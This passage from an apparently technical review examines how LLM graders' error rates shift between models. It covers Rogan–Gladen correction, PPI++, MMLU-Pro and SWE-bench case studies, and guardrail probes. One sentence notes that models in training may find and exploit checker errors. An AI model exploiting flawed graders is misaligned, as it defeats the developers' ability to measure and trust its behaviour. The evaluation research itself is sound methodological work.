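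If these rates were exact, GPT-4o-mini would prefer Claude to Qwen in about 62% of comparisons. Correcting that with the error rates from the Gemini comparisons would give Claude a win rate of about 84%, whereas people preferred Claude 45% of the time. The 74% and the 44% each come from only about 25 labels and have standard errors of 9 or 10 points, so the real difference between them could be much smaller. But when a judge's J is only about 0.4, even small errors in its rates can noticeably change the corrected win rate.

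## Error rates borrowed from another model: the MMLU-Pro test of May 2026

Fiedler corrected one model's results with error rates measured on another, which neither Lee and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had done. The test used exam questions with known answers, so the true failure rates were known. In biology, the correction turned a failure rate of 23.4% into an estimate of 75.6%.

### The set-up

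Fiedler used the biology, mathematics, law and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that the exam has ten answer options per question, compared with four in the older MMLU, and a larger share of college-level problems.

Qwen 2.5 7B served as the incumbent, a model whose answers already have labels. Gemma 3 12B served as the challenger, which a developer wants to evaluate without paying for more labels. Fiedler picked these two small models because they do about equally well on the four subjects. The exam's answer key replaced human labels.

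Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were the graders. Each grader saw the question and the model's written reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer. The grader had to work through the problem and then decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A "no" counts as a flag here.

A random third of each subject's questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. For the transported correction, Fiedler measured both error rates on the incumbent's calibration answers and applied them to both models. Fiedler treats a correct answer as the positive class, so the figures below are converted to failure rates. The estimates are medians over 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

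### From 23.4% to 75.6%

The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Biology, graded by Mistral Large | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---:|---:|
| True failure rate | 28.2% | 23.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.395 | 0.348 |
| Specificity | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| Youden's J | 0.383 | 0.094 |
| Flagged rate | 17.4% | 30.1% |
| Corrected with the incumbent's error rates | 42.3% | 75.6% |

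The grader flagged almost none of the incumbent's correct answers but a quarter of the challenger's. The transported correction uses a false-flag rate of only 1.2%, so it counts nearly all of the challenger's flagged answers as real failures. It then scales that count up to account for missed failures, using a sensitivity of only about 40%. The resulting estimate is very wrong, but its 95% interval of 55.6% to 100% makes it look statistically secure.

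The bias formula derived earlier accounts for most of the error. Sensitivity was 0.047 lower on the challenger and specificity was 0.242 lower, which gives

[0.234 × (−0.047) + 0.766 × 0.242] / 0.383 = (−0.011 + 0.185) / 0.383 ≈ +0.46

The observed error was 0.756 − 0.234, or +0.52. About 0.06 of that is sampling noise. With the error rates in the table, the grader should have flagged about 27.6% of the challenger's test answers, but it flagged 30.1%. The correction divides the extra 2.5 points by 0.383, which turns them into 6.5 points.

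Sampling noise also affected the incumbent. Its corrected rate was 42.3%, 14 points above the true rate, even though the error rates came from its own answers. Only chance differences between the calibration and test questions can explain the gap. A grader with a J below 0.4 therefore gives poor estimates even without transport, but transport added a much larger error.

Measuring the grader's error rates on the challenger itself removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise to use. The corrected failure rate is 42.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. The correction divides by J, which is 0.094 for the challenger, with a standard error of about 0.08. J is therefore close to zero in many bootstrap resamples, and dividing by it can give almost any failure rate.

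Gemma 4 31B did only somewhat better. Its specificity was 0.975 on the incumbent and 0.746 on the challenger, and correcting the challenger's results with the incumbent's rates gave a failure rate of 58.3%. Two graders from different companies had the same specificity on the challenger, which suggests that the cause was in the challenger's biology answers rather than in one grader. Perhaps some of those answers contained little reasoning once the final letter was removed. A grader that followed its instructions would flag such an answer as insufficient even if the missing letter was correct.

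### Which model looks better

A developer often cares less about the exact failure rate than about whether the new model is better than the old one. In biology, the challenger was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the incumbent. But Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower, and the transported correction put it 33.0 points lower, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points.

The correction could not have fixed the order. When both models share one pair of error rates, the false-flag term cancels out of the difference between them:

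corrected gap = (p_new + Sp − 1)/J − (p_old + Sp − 1)/J = (p_new − p_old)/J

So the correction only divides the raw gap by J. With a J of 0.383, it makes every gap 2.6 times as large, including one that has the wrong sign.

If the grader has the same error rates on both models and J is positive, the model that fails more also gets more flags, so the raw counts already rank the two correctly, apart from sampling error. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a geometric analysis, likewise finds that the true ranking can be identified if the judge's behaviour is constant and there are two possible scores. If the error rates differ, the raw ranking may be wrong, and correcting with borrowed rates does not change it. The correction therefore does not help a developer who only wants to know which model is better.

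The correction brings the estimated gap closer to the true gap only if the raw gap has the right sign and is less than 2J/(1 + J) of the true gap. Suppose J is 0.5, which makes that limit two thirds. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the raw gap is half the true gap, and the correction doubles it to the right size. If the error rates change so that the raw gap is more than two thirds of the true gap, doubling it gives an estimate further from the true gap than the raw gap was. Correcting a raw gap with the wrong sign also makes the estimate worse, because it enlarges the gap in the wrong direction.

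In Fiedler's simulation, mentioned earlier, J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other. An invented example shows how the shared correction could do more harm than good there. Suppose an old model fails 30% of the time and a new one 25%, and the grader's Se and Sp are both 0.80 on the old model but 0.65 on the new one, so J falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The grader flags 38% of the old model's outputs and 42.5% of the new model's. The new model is 5 points better, but it looks 4.5 points worse in the raw count and 7.5 points worse after correction using the old model's Se and Sp.

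On the exam questions, the shared correction made the comparison worse in all eight combinations of subject and grader. In some of these, the raw gap was accurate only because the grader happened to misjudge both models by similar amounts, and dividing by J made it less accurate.

### Mathematics, law and engineering

The next table gives the challenger's failure rate for all four subjects. The last column shows estimates from PPI++, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, with labels from each model's own answers on half of the calibration questions. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels as the transported correction.

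| Subject and grader | True rate | Raw flagged rate | Corrected with incumbent's error rates | Corrected with challenger's own | PPI++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 23.4% | 30.1% | 75.6% | 42.5% | 19.3% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 23.4% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 26.2% | 22.4% | 33.2% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 26.2% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 26.1% | 25.9% |
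| Law, Mistral Large | 66.6% | 27.7% | 64.9% | 98.1% | 63.3% |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 66.6% | 52.0% | 76.2% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 60.7% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 57.3% |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 60.9% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 57.1% |

The correction with borrowed error rates was further from the truth than the raw count in five of the eight rows. It helped in law and in one of the engineering rows, where the raw count was off by 15 to 39 points, so almost any adjustment in the right direction would have improved it.

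The transported correction failed least badly in mathematics, where a developer would also be least likely to notice the error. The two models were nearly tied, with the challenger 0.3 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.52 on the incumbent and 0.40 on the challenger, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Yet the correction overstated the challenger's failure rate by 7 points and put it 8.9 points behind the incumbent, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. A developer would have reported a clear regression that didn't exist. The raw count also put the challenger behind, but by only about half as much.

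In law, Mistral Large caught about three in ten wrong answers, and J was below 0.2 for both models. The corrected rate of 64.9% happens to be close to the true rate, but its interval runs from 35% to 100%. The main problem was that the grader was too weak for the correction to be reliable. The intervals for the difference in J between the two models included zero.

On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 80% of the incumbent's wrong answers but only 64% of the challenger's. Correcting the challenger's failure rate with the grader's error rates on the incumbent understated it by about 22 points. This made the challenger look 20.8 points more accurate than the incumbent, when its true lead was 1.2 points. Most of the large errors in the table were in the other direction, overstating failures.

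### J and its difference as warning signs

Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J when two models are compared. If J is low or the difference is large, the developer should weaken the claim rather than pick the estimator that gives the most convenient answer. In biology the warning signs were clear, because J was near zero on the challenger and the confidence interval for the difference in J excluded zero with both graders.

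Fiedler rightly calls them warning signals and not acceptance criteria. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero with Mistral Large, even with about 430 calibration questions. But specificity was 0.06 lower on the challenger (interval 0.02 to 0.10). J combines specificity with sensitivity, and the much noisier estimate of sensitivity hid this change. The same thing happened in engineering, where sensitivity was 0.16 lower on the challenger (interval 0.07 to 0.25) but the interval for the difference in J again included zero.

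The difference in J can be zero even when the correction is badly wrong. Suppose that, on the new model in the running example, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.99. J is still 0.88. The grader flags 2.76% of outputs, and the corrected rate is (0.0276 − 0.02)/0.88, or 0.9%, less than half the true rate of 2%. When sensitivity and specificity change by equal amounts in opposite directions, J stays the same and the corrected rate is off by the change in specificity divided by J, whatever the true failure rate. A developer should therefore check the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately.

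Measuring any of these changes requires labels on the new model's outputs, so a developer who borrows error rates to avoid labelling can't calculate the difference in J. Fiedler suggests spending part of the calibration budget on measuring the grader's quality on all the models before deciding to share error rates. This is sensible, but a developer with those labels can also use them to estimate the new model's failure rate directly.

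### Why PPI with borrowed labels is the same correction

Given how well PPI++ does in the table, a developer might hope to avoid the problem by using it with the old model's labels. Fiedler proves that this gives either a biased estimate or the Rogan–Gladen correction again. The argument starts from the PPI++ formula, with the old model's failure rate and flagged rate in place of the new one's:

estimate = π_old + λ · (p_new − p_old)

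The weight λ has to be chosen so that the estimate is right on average for the new model. If sensitivity and specificity are the same on both models, each flagged rate is (1 − Sp) + J·π, and subtracting one from the other leaves

p_new − p_old = J · (π_new − π_old)

Putting this into the formula gives π_old + λJ(π_new − π_old). This equals π_new, whatever the new failure rate is, only if λJ = 1. So λ must be 1/J, and

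estimate = π_old + (p_new − p_old)/J

The calibration set also satisfies the Rogan–Gladen formula exactly, because all its rates come from the same four counts. The old failure rate π_old is therefore (p_old + Sp − 1)/J. Substituting this cancels p_old and leaves

estimate = (p_new + Sp − 1)/J

In the running example, the PPI++ form gives 5% + (3.76% − 6.4%)/0.88 = 2%, the same as before. Other weights reproduce the biased estimates from the earlier comparison of estimators. Setting λ to 1 gives 2.4%, as plain PPI does, and setting it to about 0.70, which would minimise variance on the old model, gives 3.2%, as conditional calibration does.

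When the labels come from the model under test, the best weight λ is about π(1 − π)J/[p(1 − p)], which approaches zero as J does. A correction that uses borrowed labels must instead set λ to 1/J, which grows without limit as J shrinks. On the challenger's biology answers, the best weight for Mistral Large's flags was about 0.08 failures per extra flag, but the transported correction used 2.6.

PPI++ stayed within about four points of the challenger's true failure rate in every row of the table, mainly because it used labels on the challenger's own answers. In biology, however, it put the challenger about 14 points ahead of the incumbent when the true gap was 4.8. Three of its four intervals, one for each combination of grader and labelling budget, excluded the true gap. Bad luck in the choice of calibration questions seems to explain this. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration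 set in which the challenger failed 46 of 239 questions and the incumbent failed 76, a gap of nearly 13 points. PPI++ gave these labels most of the weight, so its estimate was close to that gap.

### How far the results apply to model updates

Fiedler says the case study doesn't establish a universal pattern, and several of its features may make borrowed error rates look worse than they would be in a safety evaluation.

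Both models are small by current standards. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 60.6% on MMLU-Pro for the 12B model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1%, according to a news article titled *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Stronger models may well make different mistakes, but that is no particular reason to expect a grader's error rates to be more stable on them.

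The graders were weak at this task, with J between 0.09 and 0.67. If the grader's J on the incumbent had been 0.88, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would have added about 20 points to the challenger's biology failure rate instead of 46. The sensitivity and specificity of a grader that good would probably also have changed less. A capable model can be a weak grader. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 31B model scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro when it reasons before answering. As a grader, that model missed more than half of the challenger's wrong biology answers in the calibration set.

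Hiding the final answer probably made grading harder. It also meant that the grader judged the reasoning, while the labels, taken from the answer key, record only whether the letter was right. Some of the false flags may therefore be correct judgments of bad reasoning that reached the right letter by luck. In a safety evaluation, the grader and human readers would normally judge the same complete output under the same policy, so this mismatch should be smaller, though some would remain if they understood the policy differently.

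Failures were also far more common than in most safety evaluations. This makes the test too lenient in one respect, because false flags matter more when failures are rare. If Mistral Large's error rates had changed in the same way on a model that fails 2% of the time, the transported correction would have added about 62 points.

The test's biggest limitation for a developer updating a model is that Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 come from different companies. Two versions of one model presumably have more similar styles and habits, so a grader's error rates may differ less between them. But training that targets known failures can change the mix of failures in a way that comparing unrelated models wouldn't show. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tests reused error rates on pairs of versions of the same agents, which is closer to what developers do.

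## Error rates carried from an old version to a new one: the agent study of September 2026

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li measured graders' error rates on the old version of a coding agent and used them to correct the same graders' counts for the new version, as a developer might after an update. In 59 of 60 cases, the corrected counts gave a worse comparison of the two versions than the raw counts did.

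### Twenty updates and three graders

The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. Li used these test results as the true outcomes, so a failure here is a patch that doesn't pass the tests.

Li collected 35 public submissions that all used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model enter commands. They differed mainly in the model. Before collecting any of the main verdicts, Li picked 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. In the other eight, the reasoning effort, the surrounding program or the model variant changed. In half of the pairs, the true failure rates differed by less than five percentage points.

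Four language models graded the patches for 250 of the problems, always with the same instructions. They saw the problem and the patch but not the tests. An outage stopped one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, from returning verdicts partway through, so the main results cover the other three. Three graders and 20 pairs make 60 comparisons.

Li counts a working patch as the positive class. The next table restates the results with failure as the positive class.

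| Grader | Median sensitivity | Range of sensitivity across 35 agents | Median specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.91 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.98 | 0.78 |

These graders were weak, and their sensitivity varied widely between agents. The most extreme values are unreliable because some agents had few failures. Every grader flagged the failed patches that were empty, but excluding those patches barely changes Li's main results.

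### Attenuation and differential error

The study gives these ranges for all the agents and not the change within each pair. For the pairs, Li combines the changes in both error rates into a single number. With failure as the positive class, the difference between two versions' flagged rates is

p_new − p_old = J_old·(π_new − π_old) + D

where

D = π_new·(Se_new − Se_old) − (1 − π_new)·(Sp_new − Sp_old)

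The first term is the true difference multiplied by J, a shrinkage Li calls attenuation. D is the differential error, which comes from changes in the grader's sensitivity or specificity between the two versions. It is zero if both stay constant, and it is the numerator of the bias formula derived earlier.

Attenuation has little effect when two versions fail at similar rates. If the true difference is one point, attenuation shrinks it by at most one point and can't change its sign. D can exceed the true difference and reverse its sign. If the new version fails 30% of the time, a ten-point fall in sensitivity lowers its flagged rate by three points, even if the old version also failed 30% of the time.

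On average, the two parts had opposite effects in this study. The failure rate was about six percentage points lower for the new versions than for the old ones. Attenuation alone would have shrunk this improvement to about two points. But the graders also flagged the new versions less readily than the old error rates implied, which added 6.8 points of apparent improvement. The flagged rate therefore fell by nearly nine points, so the raw comparison overstated the improvement by 2.8 points.

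These averages also allow a rough estimate of how much sensitivity changed. The new versions failed on about 31% of problems. If specificity stayed the same, a differential error of 6.8 points means sensitivity fell by about 22 points in a typical update. If specificity rose by three points, sensitivity fell by about 15.

An individual update could look much better than it was. For example, one update changed the program around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised the model's reasoning effort. According to the tests, the new version's solve rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than the old version's. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, it appeared 8.0 points higher, and with GPT-6 Sol, 9.6 points higher. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

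### How often the raw count had the wrong sign

In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the raw count favoured the wrong version. Some such errors are expected, because many of the pairs are so close that chance can decide the order. Li's simulated graders with constant error rates favoured the wrong version slightly more often, in 21% of comparisons against 18%. None of the real graders confidently contradicted a clear difference in the test results. More often, they were overconfident. In eight comparisons the grader indicated a clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive, though in six of those eight the new version did solve more problems by the tests.

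A confident reversal did occur on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, but there Li compared two different agents rather than two versions of one. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was nine points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, judging by the final state of the shop's database. With GPT-6 Sol as the grader, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

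The likely reason is a rule in the shop's policy that agents must not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check does not test for this rule, so GPT-6 Sol may have been right by a stricter standard. But its error rates against the benchmark's standard depended on one habit of the agent, which an update could easily change.

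### Correcting with the old version's error rates

Li's proposition on transported calibration, which restates the bias formula, is that correcting the new version's flagged rate with the old version's Se and Sp leaves an error of D / J_old. The correction removes attenuation completely but enlarges the differential error. In this study, the raw comparison was fairly accurate only because the two errors partly cancelled, and the correction removed that cancellation.

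The averages imply a J of about 0.32, so the correction turns the 6.8 points of differential error into about 21. A new version that really fails on 31% of problems would get a corrected failure rate of about 10%, and the developer would report a 27-point drop in the failure rate instead of the actual six-point drop.

The measured errors are close to this. The average error rose from 3.8 points with the raw counts to 19.5 with the transported correction. GPT-6 Sol had the highest median sensitivity of the three graders, but its error still rose from 5.1 to 16.5 points. In 35% of cases, the corrected rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to truncate it. Leaving those cases out hardly changes the result, so a developer could not have avoided the large errors by discarding only the impossible estimates.

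The correction did much less harm when Claude Opus 5.5 was the grader. It raised the error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before the outage, so the harm evidently depends a great deal on the grader.

### A comparison with graders whose error rates are constant

A transported correction can be worse than the raw count even if the grader's error rates never change. The correction enlarges sampling error by dividing it by J, and when two versions have similar failure rates, there is little attenuation to remove. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.90 on both versions, and each version fails on 35% of 250 problems, the Rogan–Gladen variance formula gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 14 points.

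Li had planned to count the correction as a failure if it clearly left more than half of the raw error. An internal review of the plan found that the correction could fail this test even for a grader with constant error rates. Li therefore simulated two kinds of constant grader, 200 times each. For the first, Li shuffled each grader's real verdicts between agents, but only among patches for the same problem with the same test result. This preserves differences in how hard problems are to judge but removes any dependence on which agent wrote the patch. For the second, Li drew every verdict at random using the grader's overall error rates.

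The table compares the real graders with the first kind. The ratio is the error after correction divided by the error before it. AgentRewardBench is a set of records from four web-browsing agents, and experts labelled each record as a success or a failure.

| Data | Raw error, points | Error after correction, points | Ratio | Average ratio for simulated constant graders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
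| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 | 28 | 4.0 | not simulated |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 | 46 | 4.1 | not simulated |

On SWE-bench, chance and close pairs would account for a ratio of about 1.7. The observed ratio was 5.2, higher than in any simulation, so most of the damage must come from error rates that changed between versions. On AgentRewardBench, the correction would have slightly improved failure-rate estimates from a grader with constant error rates, but it made the estimates from the real graders worse.

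The raw counts also look better in the same comparison. By the usual 95% intervals, results from the real graders and the tests led to different conclusions about an update in 18% of comparisons, compared with 33% for the simulated graders with constant error rates. The real graders tended to exaggerate true improvements, which made it easier to detect those that attenuation would have hidden.

### Changed tasks or a changed agent

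Sensitivity can fall between versions because the mix of failed problems changes, or because the new version's failures are harder to catch on the same kind of problem. Suppose a grader catches 60% of failed patches on simple problems and 20% on intricate ones, regardless of which version wrote them. The old version fails on 40 problems of each kind, so sensitivity is 0.40. The new version fails on 10 simple problems and 40 intricate ones, and the grader catches 6 + 8 of these 50 failures, so sensitivity falls to 0.28 only because the mix has changed. If the new version's failures on intricate problems are also more convincing, and the grader catches 10% of them instead of 20%, this agent-specific change lowers sensitivity further to 0.20.

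To separate the two, Li predicted each version's flagged rate from how the grader had judged other agents' patches for the same problems with the same test results. The difference between this prediction and the true rate is the error the grader would make if it treated all agents alike, including attenuation. This error averaged 3.5 points in size, and the remaining error, which is specific to the agent, averaged 6.4 points.

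A second test supports the same conclusion. If a grader treats all agents alike, shuffling the agents' names among patches with the same problem and test result should make no difference, but it clearly did for all three graders. The differential error was also statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%), compared with about 1% for the simulated constant graders. So in this data, knowing exactly which problems the new version failed on would not have made the old error rates accurate for it.

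### Better agents, less visible failures

The part specific to the agent varied with the agent's success rate. On the same problems, the graders accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the worse half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the graders accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82. The graders also accepted better agents' working patches more often, but this increase was smaller, so J was lower for better agents.

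Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 problems. On AgentRewardBench, all 15 graders accepted failures by the strongest agent more often than failures by other agents on the same tasks, and accepted failures by the weakest agent less often.

Earlier results from mathematics suggest a reason. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its specificity changed far less. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, which limits the effect of task mix. Wrong solutions by weak models often contradicted themselves, while those by strong models tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.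 Qwen2.5-72B may also have been more likely to accept wrong solutions from a model in its own family, but sensitivity fell for nearly all of the graders.

Li tested one other explanation directly, that a capable agent's closing message persuades the grader. Adding the message to the patch changed the rate at which the grader accepted failures by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Li had also expected failures to be harder to spot on problems that many other agents had solved, because such failures might be near misses. This was true of the web agents, but the coding agents' failures were easier to spot on those problems.

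If better agents' failures are generally harder to catch, a correction that reuses the grader's error rates from an older model will usually understate a better model's failure rate, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety evaluation.

### What a grader adds when both versions have labels

Li also asked how much a grader helps when people or tests label both versions on a random sample of tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone. PPI++, which adds the graders' verdicts on the remaining tasks, narrowed it to 14.2 points, while plain PPI widened it to 19.8.

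The gain is small partly because the graders were weak and partly because the versions are alike. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they differ carry information about which is better. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that the gain from a grader in a comparison equals its gain for a single version's rate multiplied by

(1 − r)/(1 − r_e)

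where r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes across tasks and r_e is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. On SWE-bench, r was about 0.6. If the grader's errors were uncorrelated, only 40% of the gain would remain. In practice, about half did, and 100 labelled tasks were worth about 108.

Li concludes that developers should use graders to screen for updates that deserve a closer look, and base release decisions on labels of both versions' current outputs. The evidence supports this when the versions are similar. It is weaker when they differ greatly, since the graders ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly.

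### How good the true outcomes were

Test results can be wrong in either direction. Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine a sample of patches, with the maintainers' fix for reference. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most graders had accepted. Some of the graders' apparent misses may therefore be errors in the tests. Such errors would explain the pattern only if they were more common for better agents, and the re-examination showed no sign of that. Li has prepared 489 patches for human review, but no reviewer has labelled them yet.

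METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The patches came from five models, four of them successive Claude releases. Here the tests are the grader, and the maintainers' decisions are the true outcome. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the tests' pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'.

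One of these updates resembles the example of blatant and subtle failures. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that failed the tests dropped from 44 to 35 out of 95, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Many patches had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which the tests don't check. If real failures were about equally common in both versions, the tests' sensitivity fell by about a fifth.

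Across all five models, the gap between tests and maintainers grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, it grew by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR rightly calls this weak evidence of a trend.

### Other fixed graders on changing models

Few studies follow one grader across releases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking in model training, notes that almost all the error rates it collects come from fixed sets of outputs. It warns that these rates may understate how often a model in training finds errors it can exploit.

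In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared 25 configurations of customer-service agents. When two agents' true success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the main grader preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs, against under 1% when they were further apart. A grader with the same error rates for every agent would also get many close pairs wrong, so the 31% alone doesn't show that the error rates differed between agents. Averaging four graders gave the same number of mistakes because they tended to misjudge the same pairs. Reweighting the types of simulated customer raised the scores' rank correlation with true success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but the correlation was only 0.68 on customer types left out of the fitting.

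Evidence from safety tests is thinner. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied graders that judge whether attacks have made a model produce harmful answers, and found that the graders' accuracy depended heavily on which model was attacked. It also found that smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge than larger models' answers, the reverse of Li's pattern, so the direction of the change may depend on the kind of failure.

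Specificity can also change after an update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. The researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. In the first phase, the unchanged threshold blocked too many harmless prompts in eight of nine main tests. In the second phase, which used a different kind of update, it blocked too much or too little in three of nine. A check of how well the probe's scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones found none of the 18 cases out of date, because scores can shift relative to the threshold without changing their ranking.

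A model update affects a probe more directly than a grader that reads text, because it changes the internal activations the probe reads. But the probe's specificity is easier to check. Harmless prompts stay harmless whichever model receives them, so a developer can run stored prompts through the new model and reuse their labels. Checking the text grader's specificity requires someone to read and label the new model's answers.

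Li's results need care when applied to safety evaluations. The agents failed on 22% to 80% of problems, and their failures were programming mistakes, not misbehaviour. The median J on the version pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the grader, and a better grader would enlarge the same differential error much less. All 20 pairs are public releases built on one program, and private development versions may differ less. The code and the individual verdicts are not public, so outsiders can't yet check the calculations.

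## Correcting by kind of output, bounding the rate and labelling a fresh sample

If a grader's error rates may have changed on a new model, the developer has three options. The first is to keep using the old error rates but correct each kind of output separately, which needs the strongest assumptions. A more cautious option is to use the old rates to report a range of failure rates instead of a single number. The safest is to set the old rates aside and have people label a random sample of the new model's outputs, which works however badly the grader performs.

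### Separate error rates for each kind of output

A grader reads one output at a time, and it may judge short outputs better than long ones. Ameur and colleagues therefore let sensitivity and specificity depend on features that a developer can observe without a human label, such as an output's length, the type of task and the number of tool calls. Write w for the share of the new model's outputs that belong to a given kind. The corrected failure rate is then a weighted average over the kinds:

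π = Σ w · (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p, Se and Sp are the flagged rate and error rates for that kind alone.

Suppose the grader in the running example does worse on long outputs, and the new model produces many more of them.

| | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model: outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Old model: failures | 400 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.94 |
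| New model: outputs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| New model: failures | 100 | 100 |
| New model: flags | 144 | 364 |

On the old model, these rates average to a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The grader flags 508 of the new model's 10,000 outputs, so the ordinary correction gives a failure rate of (0.0508 − 0.02)/0.88, or 3.5%. Correcting by kind gives the true rate of 2% for both short outputs, (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.94, and long ones, (0.0728 − 0.06)/0.64.

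The covariance rule for changes in sensitivity also applies to specificity. Long outputs went from 20% to 50% of the acceptable outputs, a ratio of 2.5, and short ones from 80% to 50%, a ratio of 0.625. The average product of ratio and specificity is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.94, or 0.965, so specificity falls by 0.015. This fall alone would add 1.7 points to the corrected rate, and the fall in sensitivity subtracts 0.2 points.

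Correcting by kind is valid only if the grader's error rates within each kind are the same for every model. Ameur and colleagues assume this throughout. The developer must also be able to sort every output by kind before anyone has labelled it, which rules out dividing outputs into blatant and subtle failures.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the new model's long outputs look more polished, so the grader's sensitivity on them falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and its specificity rises from 0.94 to 0.96. The grader then flags 236 long outputs, and the correction for them gives −2%. Averaging this with the 2% for short outputs gives a corrected failure rate of zero.

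One reason to expect this is that, in the study of coding agents, the error specific to the agent was larger than the error explained by the choice of problems. Correcting by type of task would therefore have left most of the error in place.

### Long runs in AgentRewardBench

Ameur and colleagues motivate their approach with an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled records from web-browsing agents. They cite the analysis second-hand and did not rerun it. Three graders recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the records. Among the longest runs, including those that hit a limit on length, the same graders recognised only 18%, 36% and 48% of the successful ones. With failure as the positive class, these figures are specificities. Correcting each agent's results with error rates from the other agents gave estimated success rates that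 were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 percentage points.

The figures for long runs may be based on as few as 44 successes, the smallest number that could produce all three rates. In that case, the graders would have recognised 8, 16 and 21 of them. Even so, the drop is much too large for chance to explain. Length may not be the cause, because long runs also tend to involve harder tasks. Ameur and colleagues have planned, but not yet carried out, an experiment that varies how a run is presented to the grader.

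The original paper, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), shows that the share of successes a grader recognises can differ between kinds of task. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. A GPT-4o grader recognised 89% of successes on WebArena, which has everyday tasks such as shopping and posting on forums, but 56% on WorkArena++, which has office tasks that require planning and several steps.

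The grader's sensitivity to failures, implied by the published precision and recall, was about 0.76 on WebArena and 0.94 on WorkArena++. The grader was therefore much more likely to reject runs on WorkArena++. Correcting the WorkArena++ results with the WebArena error rates would give a failure rate of 116%, compared with 85% from the experts' labels.

The same grader's net error also varied by agent. Across all tasks, the grader overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 9.4 points and Llama 3.3's by only half a point.

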